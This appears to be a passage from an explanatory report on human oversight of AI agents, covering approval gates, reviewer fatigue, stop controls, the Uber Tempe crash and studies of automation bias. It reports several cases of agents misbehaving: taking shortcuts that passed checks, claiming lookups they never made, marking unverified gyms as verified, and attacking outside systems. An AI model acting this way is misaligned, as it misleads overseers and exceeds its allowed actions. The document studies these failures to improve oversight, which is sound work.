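Live monitoring needs a cue that a person can read at a glance. One of the laboratory's tasks was to label when a fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging. The lead researcher first checked the results by plotting the left and right leg tips. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if they don't, something has already gone wrong. The laboratory used the plot only to check results, but a person watching an agent live could use the same kind of display.

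A person who checks only that the code runs and the plot looks plausible will not catch every error. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code would still run without errors, and the plot would still look plausible.

An audit can find failures that don't show up in the result. Another task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the team at first counted the run as a success. The team discovered the shortcut only when it went through the agent's steps.

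This kind of audit takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a five-agent system had to find the two US cities farthest apart among those where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone checking how they reached the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

### Reviewing plans and reviewing commands

A company also has to choose how much to show a reviewer at once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan for a whole task or ask permission for a single command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans but only 3% of the permission requests. Anthropic takes the low figure as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

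Plans may well be easier to judge than individual commands. A plan describes what the agent is trying to do, so the user can compare that with what they wanted. A command often makes sense only to someone who remembers the commands before it. There are also far fewer plans to read.

But the two percentages don't show that people review plans better. A user may reject a perfectly safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and harmful commands may simply be rare. The rejection rate depends on how many proposals are bad, on the detection rate, and on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects:

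rejection rate = (share bad × detection rate) + (share good × false-alarm rate)

Suppose that a reviewer is equally good at both jobs, catching 90% of bad proposals and wrongly rejecting 1% of good ones. If 43% of plans and 2.2% of commands are bad, then

plans: 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.01 ≈ 0.39

commands: 0.022 × 0.9 + 0.978 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

These match Anthropic's figures, with no difference in the quality of review. But if 10% of commands were bad, the same 3% would mean the reviewer caught only about 21% of them. Nobody can tell these cases apart without knowing how many commands were bad.

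Plan review also misses some failures that command review can catch. In the database example, "remove old test data from the test copy" is a good plan, but it wouldn't reveal the wrong connection setting. So the engineer should review the plan for its purpose, then separately review the few commands that could destroy something.

### How much freedom agents have in practice

Many organisations already limit what an agent can do without a person. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners about 86 agent systems in production or pilot use. Of those who answered the question, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five. In separate interviews, some teams described agents that could read a production system and write bug reports but could not change the system. Others required a person's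 approval at critical steps.

This survey's data come from 2025, and its respondents probably came disproportionately from the researchers' own networks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Wang and colleagues were still citing the survey in November 2026, but agents have become much more capable since 2025, so the limits have probably loosened.

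Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how people loosen approval requirements with experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when necessary.

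That is plausible, although an interruption isn't the same as a caught failure. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That is longer than the half hour Bainbridge thought anyone could keep watching when little happens.

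Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, but this is an upper bound, because the classifying model sometimes misclassified actions with no human involvement as having some. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible.

The last figure is encouraging for anyone designing an approval gate because, if it held for a given company, a gate on irreversible actions alone would stop the agent about once in 125 actions. However, the figure comes from one provider's traffic, about half of it from software engineering, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

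These measurements date from when Claude Code asked for approval by default. By June 2026, 62% of its users had at some point bypassed the permission prompts or told it not to ask again about shell commands, the text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. In August, Anthropic began replacing the prompts with an automated check by default. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

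### When work arrives faster than people can review it

Even when a company requires a person to check everything, people can check less and less. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed a software company whose chief technology officer had asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews.

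The company reached its target after ten months. By April 2026, it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

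The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the total number of changes grew. For every 100 changes in early 2025, about 11 went without human review. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 in early 2025, and 32% of them, or about 99, went without human review, a roughly ninefold increase.

The remaining reviews also became less detailed. The share of changes that received a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but when reviewers have twice as much to read, some probably read less of it.

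None of this produced an obvious rise in failures. Developers did not reverse a larger share of the changes or fix them more often afterwards. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading, and the automated reviewers may have done part of the work well. But developers reverse a change only when somebody notices a problem, so these figures would miss hidden failures. The figures also come from a single company with unusually generous access to AI tools.

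The evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI openly on the code-sharing site GitHub. Changes with traces of AI use typically had a human review rate about eight percentage points lower than other changes, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap. People who operated fleets of agents had a much lower review rate, at under 30%, although their rate was already only about half in early 2024, before these tools were in use.

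Some companies have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction to agents at the software company StrongDM: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." The policy is debatable, but nobody there will rely on a review that isn't happening. The company that He and colleagues studied moved away from human review as its volume grew. An oversight plan that assumed an 89% review rate there would have been wrong within a year.

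### A rule for choosing

Four properties of an action are enough to make most of these decisions: whether people can reverse it, how severe the harm could be, how fast the harm happens, and how many such actions there are. The company can apply them as follows:

1. If the harm would be severe and nobody could reverse it, and the agent's job does not require the action, forbid it.
2. If the job does sometimes require such an action, make the agent wait for a person.
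3. If people could reverse the harm but it would grow in the meantime, let the agent act within an automatic limit while a person monitors it. This only works if the person can react before the harm becomes serious. Otherwise, the agent has to wait for approval here as well.
4. If people could reverse the harm quickly and cheaply, let the agent act freely and audit a sample.

Whether the company can follow the second rule depends on the number of requests. When more arrive than the reviewers can read, the company can narrow the agent's job, make more of its actions reversible or assign more reviewers. Otherwise, the reviewers will probably approve requests faster, and approval fatigue, the decline in attention after many routine requests, will weaken the gate further.

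For severity, the company could borrow from a scale that Anthropic used to grade harm by coding agents. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0 and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. The database example might then look like this:

| Action | Main consideration | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read code, run tests, change the test copy | Easy to reverse, and very frequent | Runs freely, with a weekly audit of a sample |
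| Correct a few production records, with the old values saved | Reversible, but errors accumulate | Runs freely up to 50 records an hour, with an alert to the engineer |
| Delete production records | Severe, and over in seconds | Waits for the engineer |
| Email customers | Nobody can recall the message | Waits for the engineer |
| Shorten the change history | Makes other mistakes irreversible | Waits for the database administrator |
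| Send customer data outside the company | Severe, irreversible and not part of the job | Forbidden |
| Delete backups, or change logs or its own permissions | Disables the other safeguards | Forbidden |

Shortening the change history destroys the means of reversing everything else. The company should judge it by that effect, even though it looks like harmless maintenance and the command itself is easy to reverse. The same applies to the backups and logs in the last row.

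An agent should lack the permissions needed to take forbidden actions, since it can misread or ignore an instruction. Similarly, the automated check in Claude Code's automatic mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Anyone who wants to do that must leave the mode or run the command themselves.

Suppose the agent runs 2,000 commands a day. If an engineer spent 30 seconds on each, reviewing them all would take almost 17 hours. If 0.8% of the commands were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the engineer could review only those 16, spend three minutes on each, and finish in 48 minutes. The percentage in the company's own logs may be very different, but the company can use it to do the same calculation.

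Some irreversible actions can be made reversible by delaying their final effect. Instead of erasing invoices at once, the database could hide them and erase them after seven days. Wang and colleagues call this approach staging, and observe that there is no need to undo an effect that has not yet happened. The deletion would still deserve a gate if missing invoices stopped the company from billing customers, but a mistaken approval would no longer be final. The audit has to take place within those seven days. If the company checks deletions only at the end of each month, most of the invoices will already have been erased.

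### Stopping an agent that has already started

An engineer who sees a deletion going wrong needs the authority to stop it, a control within reach, and a state in which the system can safely halt. The engineer also needs enough time:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to halt < time to harm

If the harm is gradual, the left-hand side gives the amount of damage. Suppose the agent is deleting 4,000 invoices at 100 a minute. The engineer notices after two minutes, then takes three to work out what is happening and one to stop the agent, which halts at once. By then the agent has deleted 600 invoices. If the engineer first has to spend half an hour getting a manager's permission, the number rises to 3,600.

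Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand that it redo its work. The company should let the engineer on duty halt the agent and revoke its credentials without waiting for approval, and make clear that an unnecessary stop will not count against them. If the agent works at night, someone must hold this authority at night too.

The stop control isn't always easy to reach. Closing the agent's window may stop it from giving new commands, but a deletion it has already sent to the database can continue. A proper stop control would suspend the agent, cancel its running commands and withdraw its access to the database. Even this is little help to someone who doesn't know there is a problem. When agents at the AI Security Institute attacked outside systems, staff ended every run within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun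 three days earlier.

Stopping halfway can also cause harm. If the agent is moving invoices from one table to another, a sudden stop could leave some in both and some in neither. Databases can prevent this with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. For anything outside the database, the company has to work out in advance what a half-finished job looks like and who will clean it up. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that gave the account it was using the name of a colleague it was supposed to contact. It then waited 81 turns for a reply, and nobody restored the account's name.

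Before the engineer lets a stopped agent resume, somebody should correct the cause of the failure and check which actions have already taken effect. In 56 of the 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues judged that the fault lay in the plan, the brief or the rule for stopping, so an agent restored to an earlier point would have repeated it. An agent may also repeat an action that had already worked. In one test they cite, agents that retried after losing a confirmation message duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials, which for a refund would mean paying the customer twice.

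### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat whose job was to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

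| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects the pedestrian, but the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The software's classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and then to "bicycle"; it does not predict that she will enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it |
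| 1.2 | Steering around her is no longer possible; the software holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | The software sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The car was still travelling at 39 mph when the operator took hold of the wheel.

Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the software then calculated that it could not avoid a collision within its braking limits, it would slow the car gradually rather than brake as hard as it could to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to recognise and handle such an emergency.

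The time the operator had to react depends on when the pedestrian became visible. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road. From 44 mph, it would need about 21 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in about 1.1 seconds without braking. If the operator could have seen the pedestrian when the radar detected her, the operator had about 4.5 seconds to notice her, decide and start braking. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

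If the operator had waited for the software to recognise the emergency, however, an alert at 1.2 seconds would have left about a tenth of a second to start braking hard enough to stop. The delay made matters worse, but with or without it, only someone already watching the road could have stopped the car in time.

The operator otherwise had what she needed to stop the car. She was authorised to take over, and could do so by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing a large red knob. Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake. But she had looked away for an extended period, towards where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and attributed that failure to distraction by her phone throughout the trip.

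It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). We can't know whether a second operator would have seen the pedestrian, but removing one weakened the system's main safeguard.

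Much of this could be changed. Uber later re-enabled the Volvo's safety systems while Uber's software was driving, and allowed the software to brake to reduce the force of a crash. Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have recognised the pedestrian and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Passi and Singh apply this idea to AI agents and argue that companies often treat the user as the safety mechanism without providing the means to supervise the agent properly.

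The Tempe operator fits this description only partly. She had a brake pedal and probably enough time to use it, and the NTSB had good reason to hold her responsible for not watching the road. But Uber had designed a job in which one person had to keep watching a car that mostly drove itself, and had done too little to help her stay attentive. Her inattention and the way Uber set up the job both contributed to the death. If Uber had only replaced the operator, the next one would have worked under the same conditions.

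The engineer in the database example is closer to what Elish describes. If the engineer approves a deletion on a screen that doesn't name the database, and the invoices disappear, the log will show the engineer's name next to the approval. A manager who reads it may conclude that the engineer was careless.

The company could give the engineer more control. Passi and Singh recommend assigning oversight only with the time, training, authority and expertise it requires, and recognising it as part of the job instead of adding it to a full workload. The company could show the database's name on the screen, set aside an hour a day for reviews, and let the engineer suspend the agent without asking anyone. These changes would cost little compared with losing the invoices, and they would make it much fairer to hold the engineer responsible for a bad approval.

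Authority and training do not help someone who has a tenth of a second to act. For failures that fast, the company needs an automatic block, a staged deletion or an agent that lacks permission to take the action. In its list of failures, the company should name that safeguard and the person who maintains it, not the engineer who happened to be watching.

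## Giving reviewers evidence that shows the failure

An engineer with plenty of time and full authority to stop an agent can still approve a bad deletion if nothing on the screen shows that it is bad. So a company that has decided when a person will check for a failure must also decide what that person will look at. Gaube and colleagues set three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information is available, the reviewer detects it, and the reviewer interprets it correctly. Each condition can fail separately and needs a different fix.

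### Available, detected and interpreted

A reviewer may lack information that exists elsewhere in the company because it is hidden, arrives late or is scattered across several systems. Wang and colleagues found an example in the logs of a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of 58 failed runs, the model provider's content filter had cut off the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A reviewer who received only the answers could not have told these from real ones, although a simple text search of the logs found every crash.

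In other cases the reviewer has the information but too little time to go through it. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 82 student answers that an AI system had graded, along with sample solutions. They had 20 minutes to check the grades, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants went through the tests one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. Attention also lapses over longer periods, but here the time was too short even for an attentive reviewer.

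A reviewer can notice that something is wrong and still misinterpret it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. They told participants that the system had reached 96% accuracy in validation, then made it less accurate in stages. It classified 90% of the first ten recordings correctly, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten.

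Half the participants had to record their own classification before they saw the system's. The accuracy of these first classifications stayed about the same throughout the experiment, but participants lost confidence in them faster than they lost trust in the system. When a failing system disagreed with them, many seem to have concluded that they were the ones making mistakes. Schlicker and colleagues call this interpretation tentative because they arrived at it after seeing the data.

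### Failures that no single output reveals

Suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 applicants from each of two equally qualified groups and rejects 300 from one group and 200 from the other. A reviewer who reads all 500 rejections may find a plausible reason for every one, and nobody could identify the 100 extra rejections in the first group that should not be there. The problem appears only when somebody counts rejections by group.

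Gaube and colleagues assign this work to a separate layer of oversight, in which people examine data gathered over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. These people need to know which group each applicant belongs to, which a company may not record. A gap between groups shows them where to investigate, which individual rejections don't, but it doesn't establish the cause, because real groups are rarely as closely matched as the ones in this example.

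A gradual decline is hard to notice for a similar reason, since any system makes occasional mistakes. Only 6 of the 48 participants in the heart-sound experiment mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 reported it when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system. Yet participants caught many of the individual errors. The system was wrong about all of the last ten recordings, and participants overruled it to classify 58% of them correctly.

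This was a laboratory task with a steep decline, and the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture in the last block. It is therefore hard to say how doctors would fare with a system that drifted slowly over a year. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect such a malfunction, because they can track figures over many patients.

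Omissions are even harder to catch because there is nothing to look at. Suppose the engineer in the database example asks the agent to move 4,000 invoices to a new table. The agent moves 3,960 correctly, skips 40 in an unusual currency, and reports that the job is complete. Every invoice the engineer opens in the new table will be right. Comparing the two totals would reveal the gap immediately, but somebody has to think of doing it. Similarly, a radiologist who reads only the scans an AI tool has flagged will never see a bleed that the tool missed. To find an omission, a reviewer needs an independent list or count of what should be there.

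### Mistakes carried through a long task

An agent's early mistake may also become visible only at the end of a task. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the most common mistake (42%) was making a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In another 26%, the agent asserted something it had no basis for, such as the result of a lookup it had never performed. In 11%, it misread or dropped something it had been shown.

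In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the mistake was made. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 runs. In 41, it was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify a list of gyms, noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and then reported the gyms as verified.

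Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. Usually, the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form. An engineer who sees an agent fail repeatedly should therefore find out what it believes before telling it to try again.

Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards could have seen each mistake and reached it:

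| Safeguard | Share of failed runs it could have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent did not use | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed before the task begins | 67% |
| Checking the agent's beliefs against the actual environment | 43% |
| A rule for ending runs that have stalled | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Several safeguards could have affected the same run. Recording sources was most often judged the most direct remedy, in 20 runs, and human review never was. These results don't measure how well human reviewers perform. An AI model made the judgements by reading the records, the runs involved no people, and nobody ran the agents again with the safeguards in place. Because all the runs had failed, they also can't be used to estimate how often a safeguard would have stopped good work.

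The classification also depended on what each safeguard inspects. A person who receives the unused evidence might do much better than one who receives a finished answer. For a long task, the company could give its reviewer a short list of the facts and assumptions the agent is relying on, with the source of each, while there is still time to correct them. The engineer would have a fair chance of spotting "connected to the test copy (source: task description)" on such a list, but would find the same error almost impossible to see in a final report on how many records the agent had removed.

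### When both answers are defensible

Some decisions an agent makes during a task are judgment calls, not mistakes. For example, an agent that has to remove inactive customers from a database must decide what "inactive" means. It could mean customers who haven't logged in for a year or customers who haven't paid for a year. Either definition is defensible, but the choice affects whose records the agent deletes.

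Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that summary, through a randomised trial in which 50 analysts worked with Claude Code. All 50 practised causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what causes what.

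Each analyst spent about an hour on data from a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. The analysts faced four analytical decisions on the way to the recommendation, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

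| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only the enrolled farms |
| How to weight farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

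A coin flip set which option the agent would favour for each analyst and decision. The agent had instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

On the four analytical decisions, they went with the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would have given 50%. Put another way, analysts chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent opposed it:

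effect of the agent's preference = 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72

If nobody picked an option to spite the agent, about 72% of the decisions would have changed had the coin landed the other way. The remaining 28% would have stayed the same, and about half of those matched the agent's preference by luck.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one of the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, none suspected that anyone had assigned the agent its position.

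KIberblick reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and that on 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many analysts may have had no opinion to change. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

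Experience did not reliably protect them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, adds that education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI didn't either, though a trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest difference. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a similar pattern in an experiment that predates AI agents. Researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices, which swayed the estate agents as much as the students. The students admitted being influenced, but the estate agents largely denied it.

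The trial measured how much analysts deferred to the agent. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent had not missed an error, and nobody can calculate a detection rate from the 86%. The analysts might have resisted a plainly bad option. But the result is a problem for any plan that counts a person's signature as a second opinion, because a reviewer who would have signed the opposite conclusion just as readily provides little independent check.

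The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a given recommendation when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. By then the analysts had an estimate and the board's target, which probably made them harder to persuade.

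However, that estimate depended on the four earlier decisions. The agent's assigned preferences on those decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, a manager who questions only the recommendation may be questioning the step the agent influenced least directly.

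The trial has other limits. It used a single task with synthetic data, and its analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Almost a third had no more than two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Most importantly, they told the agent to take a side, and an ordinary agent might do so less insistently.

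Even without an assigned preference, though, an ordinary agent isn't neutral, since it chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. The coin flips at least spread the analysts across different choices. If every team uses the same agent with its ordinary preferences, several could reach the same conclusion and mistake this for independent agreement.

### Work the reviewer could not have produced

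IT之家 also reports that 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. The agent seems to have helped a great deal with the parts of the job that have a right answer, even though it made most of the judgment calls, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the analysts should have worked alone.

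People also use agents for work they couldn't do themselves, and then have to judge the result. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science use the same agent on a hiring test from a large US company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into pieces and examined the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. Because the study had only 20 participants, who chose how much to delegate, it can't establish that delegation caused the invalid solutions. But it illustrates why a company shouldn't judge such work by how complete it looks.

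Some work is much easier to check than to produce. An engineer who couldn't have written a program that moves invoices can run it on a copy of the database and compare the number of invoices and their total value before and after. A formal proof checker is a program that tests every step of a suitably written mathematical proof against fixed rules of logic, so a mathematician can rely on a proof too long for anyone to read.

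Such checks cover only what somebody has specified. The invoice totals could match even if the agent had attached half the invoices to the wrong customers. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means. If an agent writes both a program and its tests, the same misunderstanding may be in both. Someone who understands the purpose of the work should therefore choose what to test, even if the agent writes the tests.

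No test could have decided whether the farming cooperative should count every farm equally. Turner points out that in data analysis generally, the code and calculations can all be correct while the conclusion rests on choices the analyst barely considered. For these choices, the company needs a reviewer who could have argued for the other option. If it has no such person, it should record the choice as the agent's, not as a human decision.

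### What to put in front of the reviewer

The best evidence comes from somewhere other than the agent. For the deletion that the agent wrongly aims at production, the approval screen could look like this:

| On the screen | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Task: clean up the test copy | The engineer's original request |
| Target: PRODUCTION | The open database connection |
| Records affected: 4,000 invoices | A count by the database itself |
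| Last successful test of a restore: 3 days ago | The backup system |

None of these lines depends on the agent's description of what it is doing. The task and the target that conflicts with it also appear next to each other on the screen, so the engineer doesn't have to remember one while looking for the other.

A company can test whether evidence is independent by asking whether the fault that misled the agent would also make the evidence wrong. If the screen took the target's name from the same mislabelled setting that the agent read, it would display "test copy" for the production database. The company should have the database report its own identity instead.

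The same principle helps with claims that cite a source. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases. The researchers planted errors in the AI's suggestions on three cases for half of the physicians. In one, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis by citing a muscle test that was not in the information the physicians received. Physicians with the flawed suggestions averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, although all had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI answers. A link from each cited test to the patient's record would at least have shown that this test wasn't there.

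Another popular remedy, having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's, didn't help in the heart-sound experiment. Participants who recorded a judgement first did no better overall, and on the last ten recordings they did worse, with 52% correct compared with 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. The analysts who switched sides when Claude Code disagreed with them are another reason to doubt this remedy, since they had already committed to a view.

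First judgements may still be worth recording, because someone else can compare them with the system's answers. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the system's. With only two possible answers, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right:

disagreement rate = (system's accuracy × 0.2) + (system's error rate × 0.8)

A system that is right 90% of the time would disagree with this doctor on 26% of cases. The rate would be 50% if the system were right half the time, and 80% if it were always wrong. A hospital that plotted this rate could see that something had changed, even if no doctor trusted their judgement enough to say so. It would then have to find out whether the system or the doctors had got worse.

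Complete logs are necessary for this kind of work, but few people have time to read them. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Wang and colleagues excluded records over 200,000 characters from their study because nobody reads them in one pass. Logs are most useful when a reviewer can answer a specific question, such as which commands reached production last night, without reading everything else.

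Explanations fall short more often than other remedies. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study led by Sarah Jabbour, in which 457 US clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased AI model, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided level. Showing them which areas of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. Gaube and colleagues cite a range of studies showing that explanations have limited effect, and conclude that explanations do not guarantee understanding or reliable intervention.

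The trial with Claude Code suggests one reason why. The agent gave honest reasons but rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. A one-sided explanation like this gives a reviewer better arguments for agreeing. Herdagdelen and colleagues propose that agents present the best case for each option or ask for the person's view first. They didn't test either idea, and the heart-sound results are discouraging for the second.

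An explanation is more useful when it contains something the reviewer can check. "I deleted these records because they were old test data" sounds reasonable but gives the engineer nothing specific to look up. "I deleted these records because each has a creation date before March and no linked customer" gives the engineer two conditions to check in the database. If the deleted records were 4,000 invoices with linked customers, they would fail the second condition.

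## Keeping reviewers attentive and skilled

An approval screen that shows "PRODUCTION" in capital letters protects the database only if the engineer reads it. After fifty harmless requests, the engineer may have stopped reading. After a year of approving commands without writing any, the engineer may read every word and still miss the danger. A short break helps with attention, which can lapse within an hour, but not with skill, which can fade over months.

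### One dangerous command in an ordinary session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how carefully people read approval prompts. It had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the ordinary one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

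Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

That drop looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the overall result, because the testers missed about 83% of the commands even at the start. If rest breaks had kept them at their early rate throughout, they would still have stopped only about 179 commands and approved the other 874.

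Even the drop may not be entirely due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Someone who approves everything without reading gets through fifty prompts quickly, so they are more likely to end up in the late group. With one command per person, the study also can't show whether a few careful testers would have caught nearly everything or whether everyone catches about one in seven. The difference matters to a company because it could pick careful reviewers only in the first case.

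Other features of the design could have raised or lowered the testers' score. The testers had no stake in the code, and someone protecting their own company's invoices might take more care, but people who know they are being evaluated usually try harder. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. It was also deciding whether to replace these prompts with an automated check by default, and the testers' poor score supported the change because the check blocked far more of the same commands. Willison asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about a different risk, attacks hidden in the content an agent reads, but readily accepted that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe.

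A company that expects its engineers to catch 90% of dangerous commands through similar prompts should be able to explain why they would do so much better than 13.6%. It should not, however, use that figure in its own plan without adjusting it for its circumstances.

### How approving becomes a habit

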